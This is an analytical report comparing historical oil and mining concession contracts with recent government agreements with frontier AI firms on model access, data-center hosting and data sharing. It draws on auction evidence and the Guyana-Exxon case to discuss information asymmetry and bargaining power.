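# Lessons from Oil and Mining Contracts for Governments Negotiating with Frontier AI Firms

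## How oil and mining contracts work

Oil and mining contracts between a government and a company set the terms on which the company may look for, extract and sell oil or minerals that belong to the state. They often run for decades. The government, called the host state because the company invests on its territory, hopes for revenue, jobs and technical skill. The company hopes to find deposits worth more than they cost to extract. Both sign before anyone knows how much is there, what it will cost to extract or what it will sell for, though the company usually has better estimates. States have signed such contracts for more than a century, some of them very bad, and lawyers and economists have studied the results closely.

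That experience is now also useful because governments have begun to sign agreements with frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the companies selling "sovereign" AI to governments with the oil companies that held contracts in the twentieth-century Middle East. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came for a resource the country already had, while AI companies present themselves as supplying something it lacks. How far the comparison holds depends on what the older contracts do.

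### Who owns the minerals, and why states hire companies

In most countries, the constitution or a statute makes the state the owner of underground minerals, even when someone else owns the land above them. The United States is the best-known exception, since a private landowner there can also own the oil. *Granting Rights to Natural Resources* (2015), a primer from the non-profit Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), gives the usual reasons for bringing in a company. The company has capital, expertise and experience, and it can absorb exploration losses that would otherwise fall on the treasury.

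The last reason matters a lot because exploration usually fails. Westwood's *The State of Exploration 2026* (2026), an industry survey, counted 64 high-impact oil and gas wells completed in 2025, of which only 31% were commercial successes. A company drilling in a dozen countries can absorb the cost of dry wells, but a poor country paying for three or four wells from its own budget may not be able to. Some states carry the risk themselves through national oil companies, and NRGI's *The Oil and Gas Industry* (2015) ranks one of these, Saudi Aramco, as the largest oil company in the world. Most other states hire outside companies to explore for them.

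### The life of a project

Darko's *Short guide summarising the oil and gas industry lifecycle* (2014) gives rough durations for each stage of an oil project, and NRGI's *The Mining Industry* (2015) does the same for a mine. Darko relied partly on interviews with oil companies and offers the figures only as indications.

| Stage | Oil field (Darko) | Mine (NRGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1–5 years | 1–10 years |
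| Appraisal and feasibility | 4–10 years | 2–10 years |
| Construction | 4–10 years | 1–3 years |
| Production | 20–50 years | 2–100 years |
| Closure | 2–10 years | 1–10 years, then aftercare in perpetuity |

Mines are taking longer to reach production. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, put the average lead time at 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, found an average of 16 years from discovery to production across 232 projects from 1990 to 2025, so few ministers who sign a mining contract will still be in office when production begins.

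Neither side knows much when exploration begins. The state may hold old geological surveys, and it knows its own tax plans. The company knows what similar rock has yielded elsewhere and what extraction costs. The company starts with cheap methods such as airborne mapping, then moves to seismic surveys, which use sound waves to picture the rock, and then to drilling. By the end of exploration drilling, a company might have spent A$6–20 million on a million-ounce gold mine in Australia. A single deepwater oil well can cost more than that. By this stage the state has spent very little and has received, at most, licence fees and a signing bonus.

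The main danger for the state at this stage is that a company will hold its rights without using them. *Natural Resource Contracts* (Mitchell 2013), a guide for public-interest lawyers, reproduces several clauses meant to prevent this. A petroleum contract in Belize gives the company two years to explore and allows three two-year renewals, but only if the company has done the work it promised. A contract covering waters between Timor-Leste and Australia requires the company to hand back a quarter of its area after three years and another quarter after five. Under an Afghan gold contract, the company can lose its licence if it is idle for six months without approval.

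**Discovery and appraisal.** Once a company finds a deposit, it learns about it quickly and holds most of the information. Oil companies classify reserves by how certain they are of extracting them at a profit. NRGI defines reserves as proven if the company is at least 90% certain, probable at 50% or more, and possible between 10% and 50%. Mining companies similarly classify resources as inferred, indicated or measured, in order of increasing certainty. Contracts generally require the company to give the state its data, but many ministries have few of the geologists and engineers needed to interpret drill cores. By the end of this stage, the Australian gold miner has spent perhaps A$20–70 million. Darko notes that most oil projects end at or before this point because there is too little in the ground to justify continuing.

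**Construction.** Spending jumps to more than A$250 million for the same gold mine and to billions of dollars for a large offshore field. Nearly all of this is sunk cost, which the company cannot recover by leaving because it cannot take a mine shaft to another country. The geology is now much clearer, but future prices are just as uncertain as before. The state still collects only modest sums, mainly customs duties and payroll taxes. But it can now threaten a company that has a great deal to lose. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in power the obsolescing bargain.

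During production, the company starts to earn money and the state receives most of its revenue from the project. Output from an oil field typically climbs to a peak and then declines. Both sides can see the market price, but the company keeps the books, so it still knows more about costs.

When a mine or oil field closes, the company must make the site safe, secure the waste and remove equipment while the project earns nothing. NRGI therefore advises governments to write this liability into laws and contracts beforehand. Once a company has taken out all it can extract at a profit, it has little reason to agree to new cleanup duties.

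### Resource rent

Much of the argument over these contracts is about resource rent: what is left of a project's revenue after all costs, including the return investors need in order to invest. Suppose a field sells oil at $70 a barrel. Finding the field and building the wells and pipelines cost $20 for each barrel it will ever produce, and pumping and shipping cost $15. Investors need a further $10 a barrel to put their money into this field and not something else. The rent is

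$70 − $20 − $15 − $10 = $25 a barrel.

An accountant would report a profit of $35, but the company would not invest without $10 of it. In principle, the state could take the remaining $25 through royalties, taxes or a share of the output, and the project would still go ahead.

Rent rises and falls by a much larger percentage than price. When the price rises 43% to $100 a barrel, rent more than doubles to $55, and at $45 a barrel there is no rent. No company would start this field at $40, but a company that had already built it would keep pumping, because $40 covers the $15 of running costs and the other spending can't be recovered.

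The investors' $10 is the hardest number to estimate. It has to cover the risk of failure, and at Westwood's success rate a company drills about three high-impact wells for every commercial find. A government that looks only at the successful field will count one well and conclude that the company is making huge profits. The company, however, has an incentive to exaggerate how many failures it must cover. The accounts of a single successful field are not enough to determine the right figure.

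### Contract forms

Host states use four main kinds of contract. They differ in who owns the output, who bears the risk and who decides.

| Form | Who owns the output | Who bears the risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | The company, once the mineral is out of the ground | The company | The company, within the law and the plans the state approves |
| Production-sharing contract | The state, until the company takes its share | The company, which recovers its costs only if there is output | The company runs operations; a joint committee usually approves plans and budgets |
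| Service contract | The state | The company, if its fee depends on production; otherwise the state | The state or its national company, with the contractor running the work |
| Joint venture | The partners, usually by stake | The partners, though the foreign one often pays for exploration | The partners, under their agreement |

A concession gives a company the exclusive right to exploit a resource in an area for a set time, in return for payments and other obligations. It is the oldest form of contract and still the normal one in mining, where production-sharing contracts are almost unknown. Under a production-sharing contract, the state keeps ownership of the oil and pays the company with part of the output. The company receives one portion to cover its costs, then a share of the remainder. Darko points out that these contracts usually cap how much cost the company can recover in a year.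 The cap makes the company wait longer for its money but gives the state income from early in production.

Under a service contract, the company works for a fee and owns none of the oil, although some states pay the fee in oil. In a joint venture, as Oyoo describes it, the state's oil company forms a partnership with a foreign one, and the partnership receives the right to explore. The state gains a say in decisions and learns more about how the business runs. But it also has a conflict of interest, because a safety rule that raises the project's costs reduces the state's profit. Production-sharing contracts create the same conflict to a lesser degree.

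These labels can be misleading. Darko notes that a concession can technically produce the same financial result and the same degree of control as a production-sharing contract. Mozambique's 2014 petroleum law, for example, provides for a "concession contract" that includes production sharing. Anyone judging a deal therefore has to read its clauses. Still, the legal question of who owns the oil has mattered a great deal politically, for historical reasons.

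### From the D'Arcy concession to the nationalizations

In May 1901 the shah of Persia granted William Knox D'Arcy, an English investor, the exclusive right to find, produce and sell oil across most of the country for 60 years. In return the Persian government was to receive £20,000 in cash, another £20,000 in shares and 16% of annual net profits. D'Arcy nearly ran out of money before drillers struck oil in 1908. The company that grew out of the find, later BP, spent years quarrelling with Persian governments over how it calculated the profits it had to share. Reza Shah cancelled the concession in 1932 and signed a new one the following year.

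Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait granted similar concessions in the 1920s and 1930s, each covering a huge area for 60 years or more. The companies largely decided how much to produce and what price to post. Yew and colleagues argue that this control over land challenged the host states' territorial sovereignty. Their argument is convincing, because a foreign firm controlled the pace of the country's main industry.

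The first major change to oil contracts gave governments a larger share of the profits. Venezuela began splitting oil profits equally with companies during the 1940s, and Saudi Arabia agreed to the same split with Aramco, then owned by American companies, in December 1950. Iran's parliament nationalized the country's oil in 1951, and Britain organized a boycott in response. A coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Iran's prime minister in 1953, and a consortium of Western companies returned the next year under an equal split. Equal shares became the norm in the Middle East, but the companies still ran the oil fields.

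Host states next sought more control over their resources. Five exporting countries founded OPEC in 1960 to get a better price for their oil. In December 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, which declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. It accepted that a state may nationalize foreign property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, provided it pays "appropriate compensation". It also called on states to observe in good faith the investment agreements they had freely signed. Host states have since relied on the resolution's recognition of sovereignty and the right to nationalize, while investors have relied on its call to observe agreements. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but arbitrators in the Libyan oil disputes of the 1970s treated this one as evidence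 of customary international law.

Over the following two decades, many host states took over the industry. Algeria nationalized a majority of French oil interests in 1971, and Chile nationalized its large copper mines the same year. Iraq followed in 1972 and Venezuela in 1976, while Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco in stages by 1980. Many governments still needed foreign skill and capital, and the newer contract forms let them obtain these without giving up title. Indonesia had introduced the production-sharing contract in the 1960s, and Darko finds it the most common arrangement in developing countries today.

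### Terms set by law and terms set by negotiation

States also differ in how much they leave to bargaining. NRGI distinguishes between licenses, which grant rights on terms already set in law and vary little from one project to the next, and contracts, whose terms the two sides negotiate. Britain has long used licenses for its oil fields, writing model clauses into regulations and copying them into each license. Many other resource-rich countries negotiate project by project, and often agree to terms far from what their own laws or model contracts suggest.

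NRGI's *Legal Framework* (2015) explains that a country's law in principle ranks above any contract. In practice, though, a contract can itself become law. Mitchell cites a Liberian plantation agreement that takes effect only after the legislature ratifies it and the president signs it, which makes it close to a law written for one company.

Fixed terms suit a state with few experienced negotiators because officials have less to give away, whether through weakness or for a bribe. But fixed terms are rigid, and those that are right for a rich, well-mapped field may drive every company away from a risky one. Negotiation can also go well. Mitchell reports that Botswana succeeded in mining negotiations by keeping the same qualified team from one deal to the next, hiring outside experts when it needed them and writing the drafts itself.

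A state must choose between inviting bids and negotiating with one company at a time. According to NRGI, when good geological data exist and several companies are interested, an auction tends to reveal a deposit's value better than the government's own estimate would. When data are poor, too few companies bid, so governments resort to direct negotiation or to awarding rights on a first-come, first-served basis, as has been usual in mining.

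Competition sharply lowered the fee Iraq agreed to pay for work on the Rumaila field in its June 2009 auction of service contracts. BP and China National Petroleum Corporation won with a fee 58% below ExxonMobil's bid and almost 50% below BP's own opening offer. NRGI estimated that BP's reduction was worth about $750 million a year to Iraq. Rumaila suited an auction because it had been producing for decades, so bidders knew roughly what they were getting. In closed-door talks after the auction, however, Iraq agreed to bear much of the cost if war, export problems or OPEC quotas interrupted production. The negotiators also dropped a clause from the model contract that would have made the companies liable for draining the reservoirs too fast.

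## What governments agree with AI firms, and how far it resembles a concession

Governments made three kinds of agreement with frontier AI firms in 2025 and 2026. In an access deal, the state obtains the use of a firm's models. In a hosting deal, it offers a site for compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models. In a data deal, it offers data. One document often combines two of these. Most of the documents are memoranda of understanding, which state shared intentions but usually create no enforceable duties. They contain much less than an oil concession does.

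### Access deals

Five memoranda from 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with access. The UK government signed two, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Australia signed one with Anthropic in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's agreement with Singapore, and *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Chilean one.

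| Memorandum | What the firm offers | What the government offers |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | AI tools for public services, joint safety research, figures on how people use its models | Cooperation on science, infrastructure and start-ups |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Help deploying models, technical information on capabilities and risks | Cooperation, and perhaps a place in its planned "AI Growth Zones" |
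| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Exchanges with safety institutions, some access to its infrastructure for local researchers | Cooperation, with no preference in procurement, grants or regulation |
| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026 | Exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, plus skills training | Cooperation through its own safety and assurance institutions |
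| Chile and OpenAI, November 2026 | Training for civil servants, advice and mentoring for start-ups | A science ministry willing to try AI on its paperwork |

Both British memoranda end with a statement that they are "voluntary, not legally binding". Australia and Anthropic likewise intend theirs to have no legal effect, and Australia stays free to deal with other firms. None of these three texts has an end date. OpenAI and Chile committed to no investment or purchases and left what each side provides to be decided later. No court could enforce the most important sentences in the British text with OpenAI, because they say only that the partnership "may include" exploring data centers and "may include" a new program for sharing technical information.

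These memoranda still matter commercially. About a year after signing with Britain, Anthropic won the job of helping to build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and described this work as building on the memorandum. In Chile's similar arrangement, the first stage is free but public bodies will pay for any specific projects they want, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). The closest mining equivalent is an exploration licence, which costs little and often gives its holder priority for the valuable right that comes later. A mining ministry knows it is granting this advantage and can attach work obligations and a deadline, while a science ministry that accepts free training may grant a similar advantage without noticing.

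Some access deals involve more money. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million when it signed a memorandum with Singapore in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. They cover government services, energy, investment and education, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The emirate's first pilot uses AI to check food import applications, but officials make the final decision. Gulf funds were reportedly also discussing a stake in OpenAI, according to Lee's (2026) *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

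Several of these agreements contain safety terms, which are promises by an AI firm about testing, incident reporting, security, permitted uses or outside inspection of its models. In the memoranda, firms promise only to exchange information and work with the government. The firm chooses what to share, and the government has no remedy if the firm shares little.

### Hosting deals

OpenAI arranges hosting deals through its OpenAI for Countries program. The first, in May 2025, was with the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a group of data centers in Abu Dhabi with a power capacity of 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The UAE gets computing capacity within its borders, help using OpenAI's tools in fields such as energy and health care, and ChatGPT for the whole country.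 OpenAI announced no duration, price or penalty for delay.

As part of the bargain, the UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centers in the United States. The host state is therefore sending money to the firm's home country, whereas D'Arcy paid the shah for his concession.

OpenAI announced a Norwegian site two months later, near Narvik in the far north. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a plan for 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, all on renewable power. Nscale, a company that rents out computing capacity, would build the site and own it in equal shares with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. The two companies said they would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. OpenAI promised almost nothing, though it welcomed "the opportunity" to be an early customer.

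OpenAI had wanted about half of the capacity, according to Quartz (2026), but it never concluded an agreement with Nscale, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity instead. OpenAI says it will still use computers in Norway, through Microsoft, and *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still called it a customer of the site in September. The builders expect to finish in 2027. Norwegian researchers have only the two companies' promise to try, which is very hard to enforce.

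Britain had a similar disappointment. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* announced a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale to run its models on computers in Britain, especially for uses "where jurisdiction matters". In April 2026, OpenAI paused the plan because of energy prices and regulation, as ITPro reported in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Ministers had a memorandum with OpenAI about infrastructure, but it gave them no legal claim.

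In Argentina, OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a $25 billion data center project in Patagonia led by Sur Energy. According to New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia*, OpenAI invests no money upfront and buys computing capacity only after construction. Sur Energy and its financiers therefore carry the risk that OpenAI changes its mind, whereas under an oil concession the oil company carries the main risk itself.

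Another difference is that a concession is a contract with the state, while the companies in Norway and Britain arranged the data centers among themselves. The state set terms for them mainly through general law, such as planning rules, taxes and grid connection conditions. Argentina sets its terms through RIGI, a national incentive scheme for large investments. This is closer to Britain's old system of licensing oil fields on standard terms than to a negotiated concession. A government that wants priority access for its universities would have to write it into a permit or a law, or sign its own contract with the data center's owner.

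### Data deals

Data deals are the hardest of the three to document, because governments have been wary of them and because data is often shared under another kind of agreement. The UK's memorandum with Anthropic lists British "data assets" among the strengths that scientific work could build on, but provides no data. Chile's memorandum gives OpenAI no access to state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Claudia López warned that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single supplier. CNN Chile reported that Chile's comptroller, who audits public bodies, has since asked the ministry for its papers on the agreement.

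The best-known case dates from 2015, when the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, agreed to give Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. Britain's data regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospitals had broken data protection law, partly because they had not properly informed the patients. The hospitals got the app, but they had agreed to share the records before working out whether they were allowed to, and renegotiating the agreement could not fix that.

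An access deal can also give a firm data that no one has priced. When civil servants use a model, they type in questions, correct mistakes and upload documents, and the firm may be able to use all of this to improve its products. Yew and colleagues suggest that contracts should list the data people generate by using an AI service as an asset, alongside whatever the state hands over at the start. This is good advice and takes little effort to follow. A clause that forbids training on government data, or sets a price for it, is much easier to get before 50,000 officials depend on the service.

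### The argument by analogy

The case for learning from oil and mining contracts rests on four premises.

1. The state controls something the firm needs.
2. The firm knows more than the state about what the deal is worth and what could go wrong.
3. The commitment is long.
4. The gains are large and uncertain.

If all four conditions hold, the state is in roughly the same position as a government about to sign away the rights to an oil field, and the terms that protected such governments are worth copying. If only some hold, the state should copy only the terms that depend on those conditions.

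Yew and colleagues offer the fullest comparison of oil with AI agreements, though their subject is broader than contracts. They studied how Nvidia, cloud providers and developers of language models market "sovereign" AI, including in Nvidia's blog posts from 2019 to December 2025. They argue mainly that these companies have turned sovereignty, a state's authority over its own affairs, into a product that the seller gets to define. A government that buys "sovereign" computers may own the building that houses them but have little say over what they run.

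AI firms' dealings with governments have several precedents in Middle Eastern oil. While American companies owned Aramco, it presented its work as a partnership with the Saudi monarchy to build a modern nation, which helped it keep its hold on the kingdom's oil. Nvidia uses similar language about partnership and national leadership while urging governments to provide more electricity. The company that later became BP calculated Iran's royalties with formulas so technical that they narrowed what Iranians could dispute. Even after new kinds of contract gave oil states more control on paper, many lacked the staff to examine what the companies were doing. Cloud companies now offer customers control over their data, but they can still cut off the service, and American ones may have to hand data to the US government.

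Yew and colleagues' most useful example for a negotiator is training. British oil companies set up schools for local workers, but mostly to make them more productive, and the engineering stayed abroad. Nvidia says it has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. Yew and colleagues want governments to ask whether such trainees learn skills they could use with any supplier or only one company's tools. Some of Nvidia's software is open-source, but a business that wants to run it at scale needs a license starting at $4,500 a year for each chip.

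Much of this evidence comes from marketing material, which shows how companies want governments to see a deal more than what the signed terms allow. Nvidia is also a chip supplier, not a frontier AI firm, and its interests differ from OpenAI's because it profits whenever a country builds its own data center, whether or not anyone needs it. Even so, the historical warning applies, because a state can gain formal ownership and remain dependent, as several oil producers did.

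Yew and colleagues accept that AI firms, unlike oil companies, come to sell a resource, one that they say any country can develop at home. They argue, however, that a firm posing as a supplier can still be extracting something, such as land, power, labor or data. This argument fits hosting and data deals well, but is weaker for an ordinary access deal, where the government is mostly a customer. A customer's usual protections are competition, a short contract and the right to leave, none of which comes from oil law.

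### What the state has that the firm needs

In hosting deals, the state's main asset is electricity. Fenstad reports that Nscale has applied for 1 gigawatt for another Norwegian data center, in Helgeland, and is waiting in the queue at Statnett, the state-owned company that runs the national grid. A government that controls such a queue has leverage, but it is limited because a firm can often put compute somewhere else. OpenAI, for example, could pause its British plans and buy capacity elsewhere. A miner who wants a particular copper deposit must deal with the government of the country where it lies.

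A simple calculation shows how this caps what a host state can charge. Suppose the Narvik site runs at its full 230 megawatts all year. It uses

230 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 2 million megawatt-hours.

If power in Narvik costs $20 a megawatt-hour less than at the company's next-best site, and the two sites are otherwise equal, locating in Norway saves the company about $40 million a year. Norway's limit on special charges is therefore about $40 million a year, since above that the company would prefer the other site. The saving is a form of resource rent, because it comes from Norway's rivers and cold air, but it is small compared with the $6.2 billion that Microsoft had committed at Narvik even before it took over the capacity meant for OpenAI. The limit rises when power is scarce everywhere, because the next-best site gets worse, and when a customer needs its data to stay in a particular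 country.

Host states also benefit when one AI firm can easily replace another. Microsoft took the Narvik capacity as soon as OpenAI's talks failed, and Google has reportedly agreed to rent the space OpenAI left in London. A state with good sites and cheap power doesn't need any particular firm, so it should not pay heavily to attract one.

*AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, argues that neither data nor raw materials usually give developing countries much leverage over the leading AI powers. Many of these countries produce a lot of data that AI firms would like to have, and no one else has a country's tax files or hospital records. But the data is scattered across agencies and informal systems and split among dozens or hundreds of languages, and each piece is often too small to justify building a specialized model. A country that mines the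 minerals used in chips gains little bargaining power unless it can also process them, and most can't.

This argument is persuasive for data in general, but less so for particular datasets. A well-kept national health record covering everyone for 30 years is not fragmented in this way, and a firm working on medicine might pay a lot for it. A government should find out which of its records are like this before anyone asks for them.

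Data also differs from oil because use does not deplete it. A royalty partly compensates the state for oil it no longer has, but a state can license the same records to several firms and still keep them. It therefore has much less reason to grant the exclusive right that defines a concession, and it should charge a great deal if a firm insists on one. However, the state's leverage is greatest before it hands over the records. A government in dispute with an oil company can stop the next tanker. It has no similar hold over a firm that has already copied its records and trained a model on them, and removing what the model learned from them is difficult.

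In access deals, the first premise is mostly reversed, because the firm controls what the state wants. The state can still offer things in return, above all its business, permission to sell in its market and the prestige of a government contract. The World Bank counts procurement and market access among governments' real levers and recommends that countries bargain in coalitions. OPEC is a partial precedent, but its members are sellers who hold back a scarce resource. Governments seeking access to AI would need a coalition of buyers whose combined spending is large enough that a firm would regret losing it.

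### Knowledge, duration and gains

The second premise transfers best. In hosting deals, the firm knows how much computing capacity it will need and how seriously it takes each site, as the Norwegians found out. In access deals, the World Bank points out, officials may depend on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do and how it could go wrong. Data deals are more balanced, because a health ministry knows how many of its records are missing or wrong, while the firm knows what the good ones would add to a model. But an AI firm, like an oil company before it drills, does not fully know what its model can do until people have tested and used it. Both sides therefore have a reason to share test results, which is roughly what the technical exchanges in the British and Singaporean memoranda are for.

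Oil contracts run for decades, while the British and Australian memoranda have no fixed term and either side can end them. The commitment can still last much longer than the document. A government that has built its benefits system around one firm's models will find it expensive to switch, and the World Bank warns that such costs make the firm's possible withdrawal a credible threat even if the firm never mentions leaving. An oil state worries about being unable to remove a company, but a state with an access deal has at least as much reason to worry that the company will leave or impose a price rise the state can't refuse. In a data deal, the firm can keep benefiting after the contract ends, because a one-year license can permanently improve its model.

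The fourth premise is partly true. The potential gains from access are very large. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if they quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. That is a demanding condition, and the gain would come from using AI across the whole economy, not from revenue that the state and the firm divide between them.

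An oil field's resource rent comes from its geology, so the state that owns the field has an obvious claim to that rent. The profits of a successful AI model come mostly from research, chips and customers spread over many countries. A host state can tax local sales and charge for local power, but having some of the computers on its land gives it only a weak claim to a share of the model's worldwide profits. A state whose data made a model much better would have a stronger claim, provided it could show how much the data contributed.

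Governments sign hosting deals, like oil contracts, without knowing future demand. The World Bank notes that American companies laid so much fiber-optic cable during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s that only 2.7% of it was in use in 2002. It expects the largest American technology companies to spend about 2% of US GDP on AI in 2026, more than double the telecommunications boom at its height. If demand falls short, a host state could be left with a half-empty building and a power line it paid to extend. Several governments are giving up revenue despite this uncertainty. India, for example, has offered foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047.

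### The states that are home to the firms

The few states that are home to frontier AI firms influence deals they do not sign. OpenAI developed the UAE agreement in close coordination with the US government, which controls exports of advanced chips. A US Commerce Department program that promotes American AI abroad supports the agreement with Chile. The World Bank argues that a country that relies on a great power for trade or defense may choose that power's technology even without an explicit threat.

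Britain and the United States also backed their oil companies in Iran, up to and including a coup. But when relations break down, a host state has less recourse against an AI firm than against an oil company. Countries that nationalized oil fields kept the oil and could hire foreigners to help pump it. A state that seized a data center would get a building full of chips that lose value every year. It would not get the firm's models, unless someone had left a copy inside, or any assurance of buying the next generation of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence, and the World Bank recommends them for that reason. But running them at scale still takes chips or cloud services from the same few countries.

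Home states have options that Chile and Norway lack. The US Department of Energy has a memorandum with OpenAI, but the US government can also restrict the firm's exports and pass laws that bind it wherever it operates. The European Union has tried to use the size of its market to gain similar power. Its AI Office can legally demand documents and request access to frontier models, including those of American firms. According to Constantin, the office has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos model.

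## Information asymmetry before signing

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a bargain knows things about its value or risks that the other does not. A company that has already drilled next to an oil block has a good idea of what the block contains, while the ministry selling it may have only an old map. Two other problems are easy to confuse with this one. Both sides may be uncertain about the same thing, such as the price of oil in ten years, or both may have the same facts but one side has better lawyers and economists.

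If the company gave the state all its files, the information asymmetry would end. The state still wouldn't know the future price of oil, and a ministry without a petroleum economist might not know what to do with the files. Governments often face information asymmetry, uncertainty and a lack of expertise at once, and mistaking one for another wastes money, for example on a famous law firm when the ministry needed a seismic survey.

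### A block worth 50, 100 or 200

Suppose a block will yield a resource rent of $50 million, $100 million or $200 million, each equally likely. The company knows which, but the state does not. The state names a single price, which the company accepts or refuses.

| Price ($ million) | When the company buys | State's average revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always | 50 |
| 100 | If the block is worth 100 or 200 | ⅔ × 100 = 66.7 |
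| 200 | Only if the block is worth 200 | ⅓ × 200 = 66.7 |

The best the state can do is $66.7 million. If it knew the value, it could charge exactly that each time and earn

(50 + 100 + 200) ÷ 3 = $116.7 million

on average. A perfect survey is therefore worth up to $50 million.

At a price of 100, the company gets some of that $50 million, because it sometimes pays 100 for a block worth 200. The rest goes to waste, because nobody develops the block when it is worth only 50. At a price of 200, all of it goes to waste. The two prices bring in the same revenue, but a state that also wants jobs should choose 100.

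If the company doesn't know the value either and can tolerate the risk, it will pay up to the average of $116.7 million, and the state loses nothing by its own ignorance. Real companies want a discount for risk, so the state would get somewhat less, but a state without data still does much better when the buyer also has none.

An imperfect survey can also be worth buying. A survey that could identify only the worst block, worth $50 million, would raise average revenue to $83.3 million, while one that could identify only the best, worth $200 million, would raise it to $100 million, twice the gain. A ministry with a small budget should therefore look first for signs that a deposit is unusually rich. These gains are upper limits, since a company with good prospects in other countries will bargain for part of them.

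### What the neighbors knew

American offshore auctions give unusually clean evidence of the value of private information. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) examines 144 tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the federal government sold between 1959 and 1969. Each lay next to a tract where a company had already found a deposit. The highest sealed bid won, and the winner also paid a royalty of one-sixth of revenue.

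Hendricks and Porter compared these tracts with 1,056 "wildcat" tracts in areas where nobody had drilled. Every bidder on a wildcat tract relied on seismic surveys of similar quality. When a tract was next to a discovery, the firm that owned the neighboring tract had results from its own wells. Hendricks and Porter used drilling and production records up to 1980 to estimate each tract's actual value.

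| | Wildcat tracts | Tracts next to a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Share that produced oil or gas | 36% | 60% |
| Average value | $5.3 million | $13.5 million |
| Average number of bidders | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Winner's average net profit | $1.2 million | $4.6 million |
| Government's share of the value | 77% | 66% |

The dollar figures are in 1972 prices. The tracts next to discoveries were safer and more valuable, yet they attracted fewer bidders. Outsiders had good reason to hold back, because they were most likely to win when the neighboring firm, which knew more about the tract, thought it was poor, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

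Neighbors kept about 44% of the value of the tracts they won, compared with an average of 23% for winning firms on wildcat tracts. Outsiders roughly broke even overall, losing money on tracts where no neighbor bid and making money when they outbid one. Only the neighbors' bids rose and fell with how profitable a tract later proved to be. Hendricks and Porter therefore attribute the neighbors' profits to better information and not just to lower costs.

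If the government had kept 77% of the value of these tracts too, it would have earned about $1.5 million more on each, or over $200 million in all. This is a rough estimate of what the asymmetry cost the government, and it may be too low, because companies should have accepted a smaller share on safer tracts.

Private information alone was not enough to produce these profits. Seventy-four tracts had at least two neighboring owners, and serious competition between them should have passed most of the gain to the government. But fewer than a quarter of these tracts received bids from more than one neighbor, and neighbors bid less when there were more of them. Hendricks and Porter suspect that the neighbors coordinated their bids, which the law allowed.

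Bids from uninformed outsiders helped the government. About two-thirds of the tracts received at least one, so a neighboring firm that offered only the minimum risked losing. In Hendricks and Porter's model, one outsider creates as much of this pressure as several would.

### Guyana and ExxonMobil

Guyana could negotiate with only one company, and it signed an agreement just before learning how much oil that company had found. ExxonMobil had held exploration rights to the Stabroek block, off Guyana's coast, since 1999. In May 2015 its subsidiary Esso announced a large discovery at its first well, Liza-1. The exploration licence would run out in June 2018, before Esso could finish exploring, so Esso and its partners, Hess and China's CNOOC, wanted a new agreement. In February 2016 they began drilling a second well, Liza-2, to learn more about the find.

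That April, two Guyanese officials visited Esso's offices in Texas. One of them, Newell Dennison, described the trip in the Guyana Geology and Mines Commission's *Brief On The Technical Meeting Between Esso Exploration And Production Guyana Ltd* (2016). Esso had about 18 people working on Guyana, who explained the geology and showed the visitors rock cores rich in oil. Dennison decided to leave Guyana's share of the cores in Texas for the time being because the storage facility in Guyana was filling up and lacked a controlled environment.

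Esso had already drafted a new contract from Guyana's own 2012 template. When the Guyanese side raised the idea of a royalty, Esso was "not at all receptive". Dennison himself doubted a royalty would matter much unless oil prices rose substantially.

Guyana's government signed an oil agreement with Exxon and its partners in June 2016. Three days later, Exxon confirmed that the Liza-2 well had found a world-class field, according to *Contract transparency* (2020) by the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a standard under which member countries disclose oil, gas and mining payments and contracts. The agreement lets the companies take up to 75% of output to recover their costs. They split the remainder equally with the state, which also gets a 2% royalty.

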